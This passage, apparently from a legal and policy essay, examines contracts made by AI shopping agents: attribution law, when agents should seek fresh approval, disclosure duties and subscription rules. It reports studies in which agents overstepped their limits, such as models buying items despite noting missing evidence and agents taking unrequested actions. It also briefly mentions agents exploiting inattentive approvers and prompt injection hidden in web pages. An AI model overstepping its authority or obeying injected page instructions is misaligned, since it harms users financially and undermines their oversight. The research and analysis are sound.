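Under **strict attribution**, the user has bought the shoes. The drafters of UETA supported this view in their introductory note, writing that the actions of electronic agents "will bind the user of the machine", whether or not a human reviewed the transaction. Cripps takes the same position for the UK, arguing from general contract principles and citing no ruling on an AI agent. Cripps argues that this is fair because the shop can't know that software is doing the shopping, while the user decides what to use the software for.

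Cripps's argument is persuasive for the shoes because the shop displayed a price, someone with a valid card paid it, and the shop could not see the chat that contained the $100 limit. But some shops will know more than Cripps assumes. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* describes protocols that let an agent tell a merchant the limits of its authority. A shop whose system received a $100 limit and sold the £250 shoes anyway would have a weak claim to protection.

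Cripps also overstates the user's control, since a user can choose an agent without knowing how its developer built it. Proskauer suggests that a developer might program an agent to favour a partner shop over better deals elsewhere. UETA's drafters found the necessary intention in the machine's "programing and use", but here the developer's programming and the customer's use would serve different interests.

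A court could instead use agency law to hold the user only to what the AI agent had actual or apparent authority to do. A program can't be an agent in the legal sense, but UETA didn't change the existing rules on attribution, so a court could still apply the limits on human agents by analogy.

Applying agency law to AI agents would require adapting its rules. Apparent authority depends on what the counterparty believes about the agent, and a shop that mistakes the software for the customer has no beliefs about an agent. The closest equivalent is that the user gave the software a login and a payment card, and so allowed its orders to look like the user's own. For everyday purchases, the user is then bound, as under strict attribution. The results differ when the shop knew of a limit on the software's authority, or when the deal was so odd that a sensible seller would have checked. Agency law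 works better in those cases, because a seller who has reason to doubt the order can avoid the loss by asking.

The user might also recover the money from the company that supplied the agent. This works with either of the other approaches, because the shop can keep its sale while the user and the provider argue about who pays for the mistake. Providers have tried to prevent such claims. According to Proskauer, the terms of early agent devices disclaimed responsibility for what the products did and required users to cover claims arising from their use. The Future of Privacy Forum reports doubts about whether courts would enforce a disclaimer that puts all the responsibility on users.

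There is a good argument for making providers pay, since they are best placed to prevent the error and can spread its cost over many customers. But few users would sue over a purchase as small as a pair of shoes. They would also have to show that the agent malfunctioned, which is difficult if the instruction was vague. In another of Proskauer's hypothetical examples, a user asks for a New York hotel for a conference in lower Manhattan, and the agent books a room in Queens because it put price before distance. Compensation is also a poor remedy when the agent has given up a right that has no clear price, such as the right to sue in court.

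### How other legal systems treat unexpected results

UETA's special rule for errors covers mistakes a person makes when dealing with the other side's program. A mistake by the user's own agent generally falls under the ordinary law of mistake instead, where the outcome depends on what the other party knew.

In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counts when two programs trade with each other. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with an automated program. In April 2017, a fault in Quoine's systems left the exchange without normal price data. B2C2's program fell back on a price its programmer had set for such cases and sold ether at 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the going rate. The buyers were other customers whose positions the exchange was closing automatically. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

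Quoine argued that the trades were void for mistake. The majority held that the programs themselves knew nothing, so it looked at what B2C2's programmer knew or believed from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had not set the price believing that only someone making a mistake would ever accept it, so B2C2 won on this point. Judge Mance dissented and would have asked whether a reasonable trader who learned of the trades would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

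The majority's test works well for a program that does exactly what its programmer wrote, but poorly for a general-purpose AI agent, whose developers have never heard of the gym. The test is easier to apply to the gym's website, because the gym's staff know what they designed. But it would rarely help the user. Many people sign up for a year on purpose, so the gym has no reason to assume that a sign-up is a mistake.

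The UN's trade-law commission adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 for countries to enact if they wish (UNCITRAL, 2025). The text expressly covers unpredictable systems. Article 7 attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected result alone is not a reason to deny attribution. The accompanying guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.

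An optional Article 8 softens the rule. The other party can't rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The guide adds that this can defeat the whole contract or only particular terms. Article 8 gives less weight than the majority in *Quoine* to what a programmer had in mind, and more to what the counterparty should have noticed. The Model Law leaves any claim against the provider to other law.

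The European Law Institute, an independent association of lawyers and scholars, proposes more protection for consumers. Its members adopted model rules for AI "digital assistants" in April 2025 (*ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025). According to the institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II*, Article 22 limits the attribution of an assistant's actions to the consumer when the assistant deviates from reasonable expectations. At the webinar, Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, objected that this could be unfair to traders when assistants behave unpredictably. She also questioned whether the institute's "tool" approach differs from agency law.

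Tang's worry about traders is serious, because a shop can do little about a stranger's faulty software. The institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* also covers the liability of assistants' suppliers to third parties, so a shop that loses a sale through a faulty assistant might be able to claim from the supplier instead. The model rules have no legal force unless lawmakers adopt them.

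### What the gym user has agreed to

The user asked for the trial, so on any of these approaches the agent's click to sign up for it is the user's act. But the gym offers the trial only with a 12-month membership. A court that refused to hold the user to the membership would probably find no contract at all, and the user would have had some free visits.

Whether the membership binds the user depends first on how the page presented the terms. If the gym put "Start free trial" in large letters and the 12-month term in faint type below the button, the user can contest the term, just as a human customer could. If the page instead stated the charges and the 12-month term just above the button, and the agent entered the user's name and card without identifying itself as software, a US court would probably hold the user to all $493, even though the agent had no actual authority to agree to it. The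 gym could not tell this customer from one who had read the page and wanted the membership.

Other facts could change that result. If the agent had told the gym's system that it could accept only a free trial, the gym could not reasonably have believed that the user wanted a year's contract. Article 8 of the Model Law would also support the user in that case. The user's case would also be stronger if the gym knew from earlier complaints that agents kept signing people up by mistake. The gym's case would be stronger if the user had told the agent to accept whatever the trial required, or had learned of the 12-month term and kept using the gym. Under the European Law Institute's rule, the user would have a good argument even without any sign that the gym knew of the mistake, since few people expect a request for something free to produce a $493 debt.

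The arbitration clause needs its own analysis because it is in the linked terms, while the price is on the page. If the notice of those terms was as faulty as in *Chabolla*, the same click can bind the user to the price but not to the clause. Even if the agent opened the link and read all the terms, that does not cure a defective page under the test for human users.

If the agent told the user about the clause before clicking, the user had actual notice, and the gym no longer needs to prove that the link was conspicuous. This disclosure makes the clause easier to enforce, but it also lets the user refuse the deal.

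## Deciding which actions need fresh approval

An agent that explained the terms before every click would seldom bind its user to an unwanted contract, such as a gym membership, but it would also interrupt the user for routine purchases like dishwasher tablets. A user can give permission in two ways. A *mandate* is permission given in advance for a class of actions within stated limits, such as "reorder water filters when they run out, up to $25 each". *Per-action approval* is permission for one specific action, given immediately before the agent carries it out. Most agents will need both, so someone has to decide which actions a mandate can cover.

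### The case for each kind of permission

Per-action approval has a stronger legal footing than a standing mandate, because the user agreed to the specific deal seconds earlier, which leaves little doubt about the agent's actual authority. The user has also had a chance to see the price, seller and terms. A mandate written in March cannot reflect a fee that the shop adds in May.

The main objection to constant approval is that it defeats the purpose of having an agent. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, calls an agent that needs approval for every purchase "a faster checkout button, not an agent." People who get many requests may also stop reading them. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort agents into five levels by the user's role. At the fourth level the user is an approver of consequential actions, and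 at the fifth an observer who can only watch the agent or shut it down. They list three unsolved problems for the approver level: users may approve requests without scrutiny, an agent whose goals conflict with the user's could exploit that inattention to get risky actions approved, and the agent may not know which actions are consequential.

A mandate avoids the interruptions, but people tend to base mandates on things that are easy to count. Wagman imagines a family that gives an agent $5,000 to plan a vacation. The agent stays within budget but books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. She recommends that mandates also list when the agent must come back to the user, for instance "nothing nonrefundable without asking me." With such exceptions, users don't have to choose strictly between a mandate and approving every action.

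### What should trigger an exception

Seven features of an action bear on whether the agent should ask again:

- *Money*: how much the user could lose, judged against what this user normally spends.
- *Reversibility*: whether the user can undo the action, at what cost and by what date.
- *Duration*: how long the commitment lasts. The gym's $39 a month looks small until someone multiplies it by 12.
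- *Legal rights given up*: a liability waiver costs nothing on the day and may cost a great deal after an injury.
- *Effect on others*: a public post or a message in the user's name reaches people who gave the agent no permission at all.
- *Quality of the evidence*: whether the agent has found the fact the user cares about, such as whether a shoe comes in a wide fit.
- *Distance from the request*: booking the airport ride that the user asked for is closer to the request than adding travel insurance to it.

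People who supervise coding agents already consider what an agent wants to do and whether it fits the task when deciding whether to grant permission. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 98.1 percent were more willing to let an agent read something than to grant other permissions. When the agent wanted to delete files, 69.2 percent were less likely to agree, and 67.3 percent were less likely to agree when the request didn't fit the task. The respondents were protecting code and data, so the survey offers no guidance on prices or contract terms.

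One serious feature can be enough to require fresh approval. An agent should ask before buying a $6 app that would message everyone in the user's address book, even though the price is low.

### Where people draw the line for shopping agents

People are much more willing to delegate shopping tasks than the final decision to buy. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) cites a survey of 25,590 people in which 74 percent would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase on its own.

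Shimizu and colleagues at ZOZO Research tested when shoppers want an agent to check with them before buying. They built 270 cases about buying clothes and booking hotels, using concerns taken from real customer reviews. Each case gave the shopper's history, the product information, the return policy, the price against a stated limit, and the stock. They started from a case in which every factor was favourable, then changed one at a time, for example by making the item final sale or removing the evidence about fit. A few cases combined two unfavourable factors. Fifteen annotators played the shopper and produced 1,110 labels, each giving the furthest step they would allow without a check: don't buy, confirm first, or buy automatically.

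Even in the favourable case, annotators withheld approval for automatic purchase in 37 of 63 labels, usually preferring to confirm first. They agreed most about final-sale items, which nearly all of them wanted to confirm, and least about unexplained bargains and items that didn't suit the shopper's taste. That suggests a designer can set one default for irreversible purchases, but not when the concern is taste or price.

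The researchers then gave the same kinds of cases to sixteen language models, under standing instructions that ranged from asking whenever in doubt to "don't bother checking with me". Under the cautious instructions, the models almost never bought an item when the evidence was missing or contradictory. Under the most permissive one, they did so about 40 percent of the time. The models varied a lot. GPT-5 and the Gemini models mostly didn't buy, while GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini almost always did.

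The models made some of these purchases because they were following instructions. A real user who types "don't bother checking with me" has arguably authorized the agent to buy, so what the annotators count as overreach may not be overreach to that user. But in 60 percent of the purchases on weak evidence, the model bought after reporting that the evidence was missing or conflicting, which is harder to excuse.

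Under the more permissive instructions, the models bought at nearly the same rate whether the price was 12 or 90 percent of the user's stated limit, but they almost never bought at 120 percent. Setting an explicit limit was therefore much more effective than hoping the agent would be careful with money.

Because the annotators disagreed, the researchers also trained a separate simple statistical model for each person, using 30 to 40 of that person's labels. These models predicted whether the person would allow an automatic purchase in new cases, with a median accuracy of 0.79 and a range from 0.61 to 0.93. In a related comparison, always guessing a person's most common answer scored 0.68, so the gain is useful but modest. For the one annotator who labelled every case, a model trained on clothing did no better than chance on hotels, and vice versa. A user might therefore have to answer dozens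 of practice questions for each kind of purchase.

The annotators were role-playing shoppers whose reviews supplied the cases, and they risked no money. Someone who has just paid to return a pair of boots may judge the same cases differently. All fifteen annotators came from the researchers' own circle, and two of them co-wrote the paper. Those two supplied 30 percent of the labels, although leaving them out didn't change the main results. Nobody judged the same case twice, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people and how much from wavering over ambiguous cases.

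### What happened when people wrote rules in advance

If people differ this much, it may make sense to let each user write the rules. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August with 113 Americans who did not work in software. They all supervised the same simulated day, in which an agent handled email, a trip to the airport and some tidying up afterwards. Of the 18 actions the agent attempted, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

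Yan compared three permission designs:

- *Per-action approval*: the participant allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- *Automated review*: a language model had let 8 actions through and referred 10 to the participant, including all seven that were overreach.
- *Standing rules*: the participant first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, which were spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information.

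The standing rules gave the weakest protection. They blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95 percent confidence interval, 8.1 to 32.1 points). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, though that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants with rules saw fewer prompts, 10.9 on average compared with 18, but the rules did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them.

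The rules failed mostly because 114 of the 140 were "ask" rules, which left the decision to the participant during the day. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under standing rules, participants approved 133 when prompted, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Every private-data action in the simulation was overreach, so a "never" rule for that category would have blocked only overreach, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

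Most of Yan's participants put the decision off. This weakens the case for rules set in advance, which depends on people making firm decisions while they are calm and have time to think. Yan seems right that the "ask" setting is not a neutral compromise, since it looks cautious on the settings page but blocks nothing by itself.

It is unclear why these participants approved more than the others. Part of the gap may be due to people who distrusted a category choosing "never", which would leave a more permissive group to answer the prompts. But this can't explain all of it. Of the 31 people whose rule was to ask about spending, 19 approved an unrequested $12 travel insurance policy. Even if the other four people in the group had all refused it, the approval rate would have been 54 percent, compared with 35 percent under per-action approval. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel that the vetting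 was already done, though Yan did not test this.

Per-action approval was no triumph either. Its users approved 40 percent of the overreach actions. Automated review caught every one, and its users then approved 46 percent. Picking out the right actions to ask about was evidently the easier half of the problem. (Some approvals may have been sensible: nearly everyone let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight, which was outside the task but hardly sinister.)

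The experiment did not test the most promising sort of mandate, which limits the agent by amount, shop, expiry date or a condition such as "only things I asked for". Its four categories had no room for such limits, so "allow" would have permitted the lounge pass and "never" would have blocked the airport ride. The experiment also lasted only one simulated day of about 11 minutes and used no real money or bank records.

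Some evidence suggests that narrower rules can help. Shimizu and colleagues turned each annotator's labels into a short written policy and gave it to the models. The share of unauthorized purchases that the models made fell by 35 percentage points on average, but they still made between 11 and 48 percent of them and passed up more purchases that the annotator would have allowed. The researchers derived the policies from the same cases they used for the test, so a real mandate would probably do worse.

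### Where the payment companies are heading

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its agents pay for things, on 13 November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises a security check for every purchase. Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) reports that users review the items and the total, choose a card, and approve with a step such as a fingerprint scan. But OpenAI told customers that it expects them to eventually pre-approve purchases by spending limit, category or time period.

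In June, Visa announced that it was building its payment network into ChatGPT, with spending limits, approved merchants and required approval steps. Ortutay and Sweet (2026), in *Visa thinks it’s a great idea for AI agents to shop*, report that the company similarly expects people to approve most transactions at first. Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, imagined an agent asking, "Do you want me to just not check?" after a customer had approved a thousand transactions.

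Forestell's question is reasonable if the customer read the requests. A thousand careful approvals without a correction would be excellent evidence that the agent buys what the customer wants. But Salerno and colleagues found that a third of their respondents had become less careful about permission requests over time, and they cite a 93 percent approval rate for prompts in Claude Code, a coding agent. They warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may just be tired of the prompts.

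Even careful approvals justify only a mandate for similar purchases. A thousand approved grocery orders are little evidence of whether the user wants a nonrefundable sofa. Yan suggests that the agent use a run of approvals to propose a narrow rule for the user to confirm, such as allowing messages to one familiar recipient while still asking about new ones. OpenAI has in mind broader limits on spending, category and time period, which Wagman's ruined vacation would satisfy.

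### Estimating when a question is worth asking

A simple calculation gives a starting point. Let *p* be the chance that the action is a mistake, *L* the loss if it is, and *c* the cost of interrupting the user. If the user would catch every mistake, the agent should ask when

*p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose an interruption costs the user $1 in time and attention. An agent wants to reorder an $18 water filter that the user can return. It estimates a 3 percent chance of error and a $5 loss for return postage. The expected loss is $0.15, so the agent should order the filter without asking. For the gym contract, a 10 percent chance of error and a $493 loss give an expected loss of $49.30, so the agent should ask. These numbers are illustrative, but asking about the gym contract would be worthwhile at any chance of error above about 0.2 percent.

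A long commitment can make even a cheap item require fresh approval. If the filter comes only as a 12-month subscription with no cancellation, the possible loss is $216, and a 3 percent chance of error makes the expected loss $6.48.

Users don't catch every mistake, so the left side should also include the share they would catch. Yan's participants blocked about 60 percent of overreach when they approved each action. At that rate, asking about the gym saves roughly $30 on average, still far more than $1.

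Whether to ask about the filter depends more on how much the interruption burdens the user. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each decision, worth about 7 cents at $30 an hour. By that estimate, the agent should ask about the filter too. But those participants were already at the screen, and a user interrupted at work also loses track of what they were doing. An *unnecessary question*, a request for approval that neither the task nor the principal's instructions required, may also lead the user to give less attention to the next request, which might be about the gym.

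### Where the calculation fails

The calculation depends on how well the agent estimates its own errors. If the agent thinks there is a 0.1 percent chance that the user doesn't want the gym contract, the expected loss comes to 49 cents and it signs up without asking. An agent that missed the 12-month term would do worse, because it would put the loss at zero. The agent is therefore most likely to skip the question when it has misunderstood the deal and the user needs to be asked.

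The estimates should therefore come from something other than the agent's own confidence, such as its record on similar actions. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, 1,000 purchases without an error suggest a true error rate below about 0.3 percent. If the user reviewed only the first 50, the record only supports a rate below 6 percent.

A second model can also check the evidence. Shimizu and colleagues had a cheaper model judge, before each purchase, whether the product information answered the shopper's main concern. If it didn't, the agent had to confirm with the user. This check stopped every purchase based on weak evidence, while the agents' own reading of the evidence would have caught only 60 percent of them. Under the most permissive instruction, the check required 181 confirmations, compared with 657 if the agent always asked. These results somewhat overstate how well the method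 works, because the researchers wrote the product information so that the evidence was either clearly present or clearly absent.

Small losses can also add up. An agent that has the wrong filter size on file will order the wrong filter every time, and each order will fall below the threshold. A mandate needs caps on both total spending and each purchase, and preferably an expiry date. The agent should also count losses to other people, not just the user's money.

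The expected-loss calculation doesn't apply to some actions. A doctor needs the patient's consent to a procedure even if it is free and almost harmless, and some uses of personal data require the person's consent whatever the data is worth. The agent can't skip consent in these cases just because the expected loss is only 15 cents. A right to sue over an injury doesn't fit the calculation either, because nobody can price it sensibly before the injury happens.

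Arbitration clauses are so common in online terms that if an agent stopped to ask about each one, its user would soon approve everything. As a compromise, a user can reasonably accept them in advance for small purchases, provided the mandate mentions them. The defaults below assume that ordinary software enforces the limits and that silence from the user never counts as approval.

| Action | A mandate is enough if | Ask first if | Do not proceed if |
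|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | The user asked for this kind of item, the price is within the limits, returns are cheap, and the agent has confirmed the features that matter | The item is final sale or a substitute, the seller is unfamiliar, the price is unusual for this user, or key evidence is missing | The price exceeds the user's ceiling and the user has not agreed to raise it |
| Free sign-up | The task needs the account, the site takes no card details, and the user can close the account at any time | The site wants sensitive data or access to the user's contacts | The user has ruled out sharing that data |
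| Paid sign-up or free trial | The agent is renewing a plan that the user chose, on the same terms and within the limits | The plan is new, has a minimum term, or starts charging after a trial, as the gym's does | The user asked for something free and has not approved the charges |
| Arbitration clause | The purchase is small and the mandate expressly accepts such clauses | The contract is long or expensive, or could involve injury | The user has refused such clauses |
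| Liability waiver | Never by default | The agent finds any waiver of injury claims | The user has not approved this waiver, or the law requires the user to sign in person |

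## What the agent must disclose before asking

When an agent stops to ask about the gym membership, it has to pick out the facts that the user needs and link to the rest. A court might accept the full terms as notice if the agent pasted them into the chat or linked to them, but hardly any user would read them.

### How few people read online terms

The best evidence comes from people who were shopping for themselves. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies (*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, 2014). Only one or two in 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read at most a small part of it. In a 2009 working paper with a slightly smaller sample, Bakos and colleagues counted anyone who kept the licence open for at least one second and still found a rate of only 0.1 to 0.2 percent.

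Bakos and colleagues were testing an argument that economists and some judges have used against regulating contract terms. The argument is that a minority of careful readers protects all buyers, because sellers don't want to lose those readers. In a numerical example from the original theory, a third of buyers had to be informed for this to work. Bakos and colleagues estimated that a software seller would be better off losing every buyer who read the licence than adding one buyer-friendly term on maintenance and support.

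Experiments with absurd terms have found much the same neglect. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) invited 543 people to join a fake social network called NameDrop. The participants were undergraduates in a communications class, according to a blog post by law professor Jeff Sovern. The terms of service gave the company each user's first-born child and let it share data with employers and the US National Security Agency. Ninety-eight percent of the participants missed these clauses. According to an abstract posted by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 74 percent skipped the privacy policy, and readers spent an average of 73 seconds on the policy and 51 seconds on the terms.

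The researchers later repeated the experiment with 500 people aged 50 and over, York University's news site, YFile, reported in *Service agreement sees internet users consenting to give up a kidney* (2022). This time 77.6 percent accepted the privacy policy without opening it, and 83.4 percent accepted terms of service that required them to give up a kidney or other "redundant organ".

Nobody who joined NameDrop would actually have lost a kidney, and some participants may have read the clause and taken it for a joke. But the software shoppers were considering real purchases, and far fewer of them opened the document.

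A more prominent link is unlikely to solve the problem. Marotta-Wurgler (2012), in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, found that the prominence of a software licence had little effect on how many shoppers read it. Those who did read it were equally likely to buy regardless of its terms. All these studies concern long documents, so they don't establish that people will read a short message from an agent. But an 80-word message takes about 20 seconds to read at ordinary speed, less time than NameDrop's few readers spent on its terms.

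### How courts judge the screen

Courts look at whether the notice was conspicuous, not whether the user read it, so these cases depend on the details of the screen. In *Dahdah v. Rocket Mortgage, LLC* (2026), the Sixth Circuit drew four questions from earlier cases: whether the page was uncluttered, whether the notice was close to the button, whether its type made the link stand out, and whether someone making this kind of deal would expect terms. The notice was in small type, but it was directly below the button, and the link was in contrasting blue. Proskauer notes that the court also gave weight to the continuing relationship the user could expect.

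In *Schlueter-Beckner v. SimpliSafe, Inc.* (2026), an unpublished August ruling, the Ninth Circuit examined several notices in one sign-up process. Two customers had bought home-security equipment from SimpliSafe's website and signed up for a trial of its alarm monitoring. SimpliSafe wanted to send their lawsuit to arbitration.

The notice at checkout failed because of its design. It was in grey type that looked about half the size of the text on the "Place order" button, and it was far from the button. Just above the notice, SimpliSafe had used larger navy italics to warn customers that it would save their card details, so it evidently knew how to make text stand out. The page had another notice on the right, but customers filled in all their details on the left, and SimpliSafe could not prove that they had used the right-hand button.

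The first two forms for the trial failed to bind customers because of their wording. The notice referred to "Terms and Consent to Communicate, for Notifications and Alerts", which suggested that the terms were only about messages. It also treated "submitting this number" as agreement, but the button was labelled "Next". One customer then saw another form, which both sides accepted had created an arbitration agreement, so the court sent his claims to arbitration even though the terms on the earlier pages had not bound him.

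Judges can also disagree about the same screen. In the Eleventh Circuit's *Tejon v. Zeus Networks, LLC* (2026), Judge Branch dissented, finding the small grey link conspicuous because it was underlined, contrasted with the black background and sat directly under the subscription buttons. The majority objected that the notice never mentioned arbitration, and suggested that Zeus could have labelled the link "ARBITRATION AGREEMENT". In most of these cases, though, a company could pass the test without indicating what its terms contained.

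In a chat window, if the gym's agent links to the terms and then answers six questions about the swimming pool, the notice has scrolled out of view by the time the sign-up button appears. In *Chabolla*, the Ninth Circuit pointed to a simple remedy, a sentence that names the button and explains that clicking it means agreeing to the terms. The agent should put that sentence right beside the button. National Law Review's *From Click to Contract* (2026) also advises companies to write "Terms of Service" instead of "TOS".

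### What subscription law requires

Consumer statutes go further than these cases by regulating what the seller tells the customer about the deal. The gym's trial is a *negative option*, meaning that the seller treats the customer's silence as consent to a charge. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Click to Join, Hard to Leave* (2026) classifies automatic renewals and free trials that become paid plans as negative options.

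The main federal statute on such online sales is the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA). Under ROSCA, a seller must clearly and conspicuously disclose all material terms before obtaining the customer's billing information. The seller must also get the customer's express informed consent before charging them and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

ROSCA was central to the Federal Trade Commission's case against Amazon over Prime, its paid membership. The FTC accused Amazon of enrolling people without their consent and making it hard to cancel. In September 2025, shortly before the trial, Judge John Chun ruled that Amazon had violated ROSCA by taking customers' billing information before disclosing Prime's terms. Amazon settled later that month for $2.5 billion, made up of a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, without admitting wrongdoing. It also agreed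 to give customers a clear button for declining Prime and, during sign-up, to disclose the price, the charge dates, the automatic renewal and how to cancel.

The gym's sales agent would risk the same violation if it took a card number first and explained the 12-month term afterwards. Whether it would is less clear if the agent already has the customer's card on file from an earlier purchase. The agent would be safest disclosing the terms before selecting that card for the new subscription.

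The FTC tried to add more detailed duties in its 2024 "click-to-cancel" rule. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the rule down on 8 July 2025 because the agency had skipped a required preliminary analysis, according to McDermott's *FTC seeks public input on revamp of Negative Option Rule*. The ruling restored the 1973 version, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding*. That version covers only prenotification plans, such as book clubs that announce each selection and ship it unless the member declines.

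In March 2026 the FTC asked for public comments on a new negative option rule. It could now propose one or drop the matter, according to Covington's *FTC Launches New Rulemaking on the Negative Option Rule* (2026). It does not appear to have proposed anything since. It can still enforce ROSCA and the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, which Jones Day's *FTC Revives Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026) identifies as its two main tools against negative option subscriptions. New York City also has its own rule on easy cancellation, which took effect on 1 October, according to Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett's *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1* (2026).

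The EU's 2011 Consumer Rights Directive requires a trader to prominently state the product's main characteristics, the total price and any minimum term directly before a consumer places an online order that costs money. The order button must read "order with obligation to pay" or something equally unambiguous. Otherwise, the order does not bind the consumer.

In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice considered a Booking.com hotel reservation that a customer had made by pressing a button marked "complete booking" in German. The court held that only the words on the button count, so a clear price elsewhere on the page doesn't make up for a vague label. In 2024 it applied the rule to an obligation to pay that depended on a later condition. A European gym would therefore take a serious risk by labeling a button "Start free trial" if pressing it also commits the customer to a year's membership.

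### Nine things to check

These laws bind sellers, but they also suggest what a user's agent should look for. Together with the material-risk standard from medical consent, they lead to a list of nine items:

- *Counterparty*: the business that will charge the card, which may not be the brand on the page.
- *Item*: the exact product or plan, including any difference from what the user requested.
- *Total price*: everything the user must pay, with fees and all the payments in a minimum term.
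- *First charge*: its date and amount.
- *Duration*: the minimum term, and whether the contract renews by itself.
- *Cancellation and refunds*: the deadline, the method and the cost.
- *Rights given up*: a liability waiver, an arbitration clause or a similar term.
- *Data shared*: anything beyond what the seller needs to fill the order.
- *Unverified facts*: anything on this list that the agent looked for and couldn't establish.

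The agent should check all nine items every time but mention only those that could affect the user's decision. For a returnable $18 water filter, the seller, the product and the price may be enough.

When a message is short, the user can't tell whether the agent found no cancellation fee or never checked for one. The last item on the list reduces this problem. If the agent reliably reports what it couldn't establish, a message that doesn't mention a fee gives the user some reason to think the agent checked and found none.

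### When the agent reads the page for the user

Bakos and colleagues concluded in 2014 that opening a licence takes shoppers little effort, and that the main obstacle is reading and understanding it. An AI agent removes much of that obstacle. If millions of shoppers used agents that reported harsh terms, the careful minority in the economists' theory could become a majority, and sellers would have a reason to compete by offering better terms. Shoppers would still have to act on the reports, though, and the few who read licences in Marotta-Wurgler's data bought as readily under bad ones as under good ones.

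The user also reads the agent's message instead of the web page, so large type on the gym's page doesn't help if the agent leaves the term out. An agent can hide a term as effectively as any designer, for example by mentioning the waiver after three paragraphs about the equipment. It is therefore worth checking the agent's messages for the faults that made SimpliSafe's notices fail.

The agent can also misread the page. It might skip a linked document, miss a fee that appears only in an image, or report a price from an old version of the page. The page may also contain hidden instructions meant to manipulate the agent (prompt injection). Whenever it can, the agent should take the price and the term from the final checkout page and compare them with the linked terms and conditions. If they conflict, the agent should tell the user before the user decides.

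The button label "Order with obligation to pay" is meant to make a person hesitate, but an agent that has decided to finish a sign-up may click it anyway. Software can easily recognize the label, so an agent working on a request for something free should stop whenever the last button mentions payment.

It is unsettled whether a customer gives "express informed consent" under ROSCA when only their agent has read the disclosures. The gym could argue that it disclosed everything and can't control what a stranger's software passes on. A customer could reply that the law requires the consumer's own informed consent, and that treating the agent's click as the customer's doesn't mean the customer knew the terms. A regulator would probably have little interest in a seller with a clear page, unless the seller knew about such mistakes and kept charging.

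### What the agent must disclose about itself

A business's agent should make clear that it is an AI, and in some places the law requires this. California prohibits using a bot to encourage a sale by misleading people into thinking it is human. Utah requires a business to disclose that its chatbot is AI if a customer clearly asks. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design systems so that people who deal with them directly know they are AI, unless this is obvious. Giacomelli learned that BMW Toronto's Quinn was a chatbot only when an employee withdrew its offer. He might have bargained differently if he had known earlier.

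A user who opens their own assistant already knows that it is software, but the seller may not. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) observe in *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief, that agents now present their users' credentials and so look like the users to the other side. The seller then has no way to refuse a request that exceeds what the user allowed. An agent that identifies itself and states its limits also strengthens its user's case against an unwanted contract. But some shops block agents, so an agent that identifies itself may be turned away from shops that would have let it in disguised.

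The agent must also disclose whom it works for and who pays it. These facts are least obvious when a shop supplies the shopper's assistant. Amazon's Alexa for Shopping, introduced in May 2026, uses a customer's shopping history and preferences to recommend products. According to a brief by Genasci Smith and colleagues, Amazon doesn't tell customers how it weighs its own products against alternatives, or whether its profits and advertising deals affect the recommendations.

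In the US, the FTC's endorsement guidelines require disclosure of connections that might materially affect an endorsement's credibility. Genasci Smith and colleagues think the guidelines should in theory cover agents, but don't know whether regulators will apply them when an agent acts by itself. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that a provider may violate antitrust or consumer protection law if it charges sellers for a place in its agent's listings or favours its own goods.

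### Why disclosing a conflict may not be enough

Suppose the gym pays the agent's developer $20 for each new member. If the agent discloses the commission, the user learns that the recommendation may be biased, but not whether it is. The gym across the street might offer a trial without a membership, but the user won't hear about the trial if the agent has left that gym out of the results.

Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure works only if people have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and somewhere else to go if they dislike what they learn. An agent's users may never see the options it rejected. Their brief therefore proposes a legal duty of loyalty, like the one a lawyer owes a client, which would require agents' developers and deployers to serve the user's best interests within the delegated task.

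The duty would fall on companies because software has no assets and can't be sued. It would include four obligations:

- disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent
- don't steer users toward the company's own products or partners in ways that materially harm their interests
- use the data collected during a task only for that task, unless the user gives informed consent to something else
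- obtain the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions

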